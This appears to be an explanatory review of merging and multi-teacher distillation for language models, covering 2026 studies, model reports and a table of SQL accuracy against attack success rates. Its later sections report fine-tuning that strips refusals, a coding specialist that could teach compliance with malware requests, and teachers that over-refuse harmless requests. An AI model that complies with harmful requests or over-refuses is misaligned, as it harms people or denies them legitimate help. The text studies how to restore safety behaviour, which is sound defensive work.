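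The merge may matter mainly as a good starting point for distillation. When Chang and colleagues started from their document-reading specialist alone, distillation raised its score from 68.4 to 69.7, almost the same result as starting from the merge. That specialist had already trained on data from several fields, so a narrow coding specialist might be a worse starting point. Merging can also reduce the overlap, as in Liang and colleagues' public experiment, where the finance specialist's overlap fell from 84.1% to 83.3%. They recommend measuring the overlap with and without merging before choosing.

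General reasoning still lagged after distillation, so Liang and colleagues merged again, averaging the student with the general-reasoning specialist, and ran ten more updates. The merge raised general reasoning to the specialist's level but reduced the student's overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist from 85.3% to 78.1%. The student's domain reasoning declined unless that specialist was used as a teacher again. A developer who merges a coding specialist back in to recover lost coding skill will therefore probably need to use the safety specialist as a teacher again too.

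### Why merging works better on specialists that stay close

Merging recovered about 99% of the specialists' gains in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but at most 42.3% in Liang and colleagues' main experiment. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to drift, or how much training changed the specialists. Xie and colleagues trained their specialists by reinforcement learning alone, which tends to make small changes to a model, while Liang and colleagues' specialists had also gone through long training on example answers.

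Simple calculus suggests why distance matters. For small changes, the effects of two task vectors on a model's output roughly add up. The next term in the approximation depends on both vectors together:

$$\tau_1^{\top} H\,\tau_2$$

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Tripling both vectors triples their separate effects to a first approximation but multiplies this joint term by nine. The longer the vectors, the more each specialist's changes alter what the other's changes do.

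Skills also differ in how they respond to a partial change. Liang and colleagues moved the starting model's weights step by step towards each specialist's. Business understanding improved most in the early steps, and averaging recovered 74% of its improvement. General reasoning and the multi-step business tasks gained little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. Averaging seven models moves the starting model only one seventh of the way along each task vector, which left general reasoning and the multi-step tasks below their starting level.

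Plain averaging can perform badly even when specialists have stayed close, so a poor result doesn't prove that they are too far apart to merge. In Ma, Wei and colleagues' experiment, averaging three specialists kept a third of each task vector and recovered 32.8% of the gain, about what one would expect if skill grew in proportion to the share kept. Task arithmetic with better coefficients recovered 85.7%.

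Comparing the two main studies doesn't isolate drift, because they also differ in the number of specialists, the kinds of task and the amount of tuning. Xie and colleagues found that merging worked less well with smaller models and with specialists whose skills overlapped. The best controlled evidence is still the experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained one pair of specialists harder until its merge collapsed.

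*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which replacing a teacher showed that distillation is sensitive to mismatches between teacher and student. The survey also covers Δ-MOPD, a variant for specialists with different starting points. It calculates how a specialist's output scores have changed from its own starting point and adds that change to the student's initial scores, much as task arithmetic does with weights.

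### Whether on-policy training is worth its cost

Xie and colleagues question whether the student needs to write its own training answers. They compared on-policy distillation with three methods that use less compute, on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The simplest method trains on specialists' answers after removing the wrong ones. All four methods reached nearly the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation took 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU-hours of training as the simplest one.

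They then repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy training. When they chose better answers and tuned the learning rate for the simple method, the gap shrank every time. The learning rate alone changed the simple method's score by up to 11.3 points, so an untuned baseline can easily make a new method look good.

On tests outside the specialists' fields, the 8-billion-weight model trained on specialists' answers lost 3.0 points in one set of skills and 2.0 in the other. With on-policy distillation, it lost 0.8 points in the first set and gained 0.6 in the second. If a developer combines only coding specialists, refusals are outside their fields too, so training on their answers could save computing time but weaken refusals. Xie and colleagues didn't measure this.

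*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) offers some evidence that the choice of distillation method matters for safety. It used a small model trained for safety from its earliest stage to teach an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics and measured how much more often attacks on it succeeded. On-policy distillation protected refusals better than training on the teacher's answers, which could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

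### Which 2026 models use it

Multi-teacher distillation has spread quickly among large models. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and MiMo-V2-Flash among its users. According to Chang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 compares the full set of token probabilities. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for areas that no specialist covers, and Liang and colleagues took their self-teacher from it. Some developers instead train on specialists' written answers, as Xie and colleagues report for MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash.

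KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built from five specialists, in software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web programming and general knowledge. The team first trained this model, the student, on the specialists' answers, then switched to on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to its own text. In long coding sessions, that text can differ so much from what a specialist would write that the probabilities become unreliable. The team therefore gives less weight to tokens where the two models' top choices differ, and stops learning from the rest of an answer if the disagreement continues.

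The KwaiKAT Team chose distillation because, in their account, merging tends to improve one field at the expense of another. Their published results compare the finished model with rival models, not with a merge of the same specialists, so the results don't test that claim. The team also had no specialist model for safety.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) comes closer to the combination of code and refusal. The company trained seven specialists for this 314-billion-weight model, including one for software engineering and one for chat. The chat specialist was trained to respond safely to harmful requests and helpfully to harmless ones. Motif 3 fixed 76.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, but the published results include no test of refusals, so they don't show whether the model retained the chat specialist's safety training.

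### Distilling from a safety teacher

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test with a separate safety teacher in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They fine-tuned aligned models to write SQL queries, with 1,500 harmful examples mixed in, so the models learned the skill but lost their refusals. To repair each model, they used the aligned original as the teacher for harmful requests and the damaged model itself as the teacher for SQL tasks.

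Their algorithm compares the student with its teachers on stored examples and has no step in which the student writes its own answers, so it is ordinary off-policy distillation despite the title. The table shows results when the harmful training, the repair and the test all used each model's normal chat format. RESTA is the safety-vector method of Bhardwaj and colleagues.

| Model | Version | SQL queries exactly right | Attack success rate |
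|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Aligned original | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Two teachers | 62.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | RESTA | 60.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Aligned original | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two teachers | 69.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RESTA | 69.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Aligned original | 0.0% | 2.4% |
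| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuned | 69.3% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Two teachers | 68.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | RESTA | 68.6% | 5.6% |

Distilling from two teachers restored nearly all the lost refusals and kept the skill. RESTA came close in these favourable conditions, but its results fell much further when the repair and test used a bare prompt format. In that format, RESTA's Llama model wrote only 3.6% of queries correctly and answered 53.1% of harmful requests, compared with 56.6% and 28.3% for the two-teacher model. The aligned Llama teacher answered 18.6% of the harmful requests in the same format, so part of the two-teacher model's remaining weakness came from that teacher.

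Guo and colleagues report only task scores and attack success rates, so the repaired models may also refuse too many harmless requests. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows how distillation could cause this. In one set-up, a Gemma-3 teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the student 10%, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have refused about three times as many. The researchers changed the prompt format for their experiment, which brought the starting rates to 12% for the teacher and 19.5% for the student.

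A student model doesn't have to inherit its teacher's over-refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the trained student showed no over-refusal on the same instructions. This is an easy test, though, because the instructions are everyday requests.

Using different teachers for different prompts can also go wrong. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) divided safety prompts between the original model and a version retrained for safety. The student matched neither the safety of the retrained teacher nor the expressiveness of the original, and it did worse than a student taught only by the retrained teacher.

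Code and refusal may be easier to divide, since most coding requests are harmless. But a request to write malware belongs to both domains. According to *MOPD-Router*, most systems choose the teacher from the prompt's domain label. If that label is "code", a coding specialist with weak refusals will teach the student to comply. Developers therefore need to find malicious coding requests in the training data and assign them to the safety teacher, along with similar harmless requests that the student should answer.
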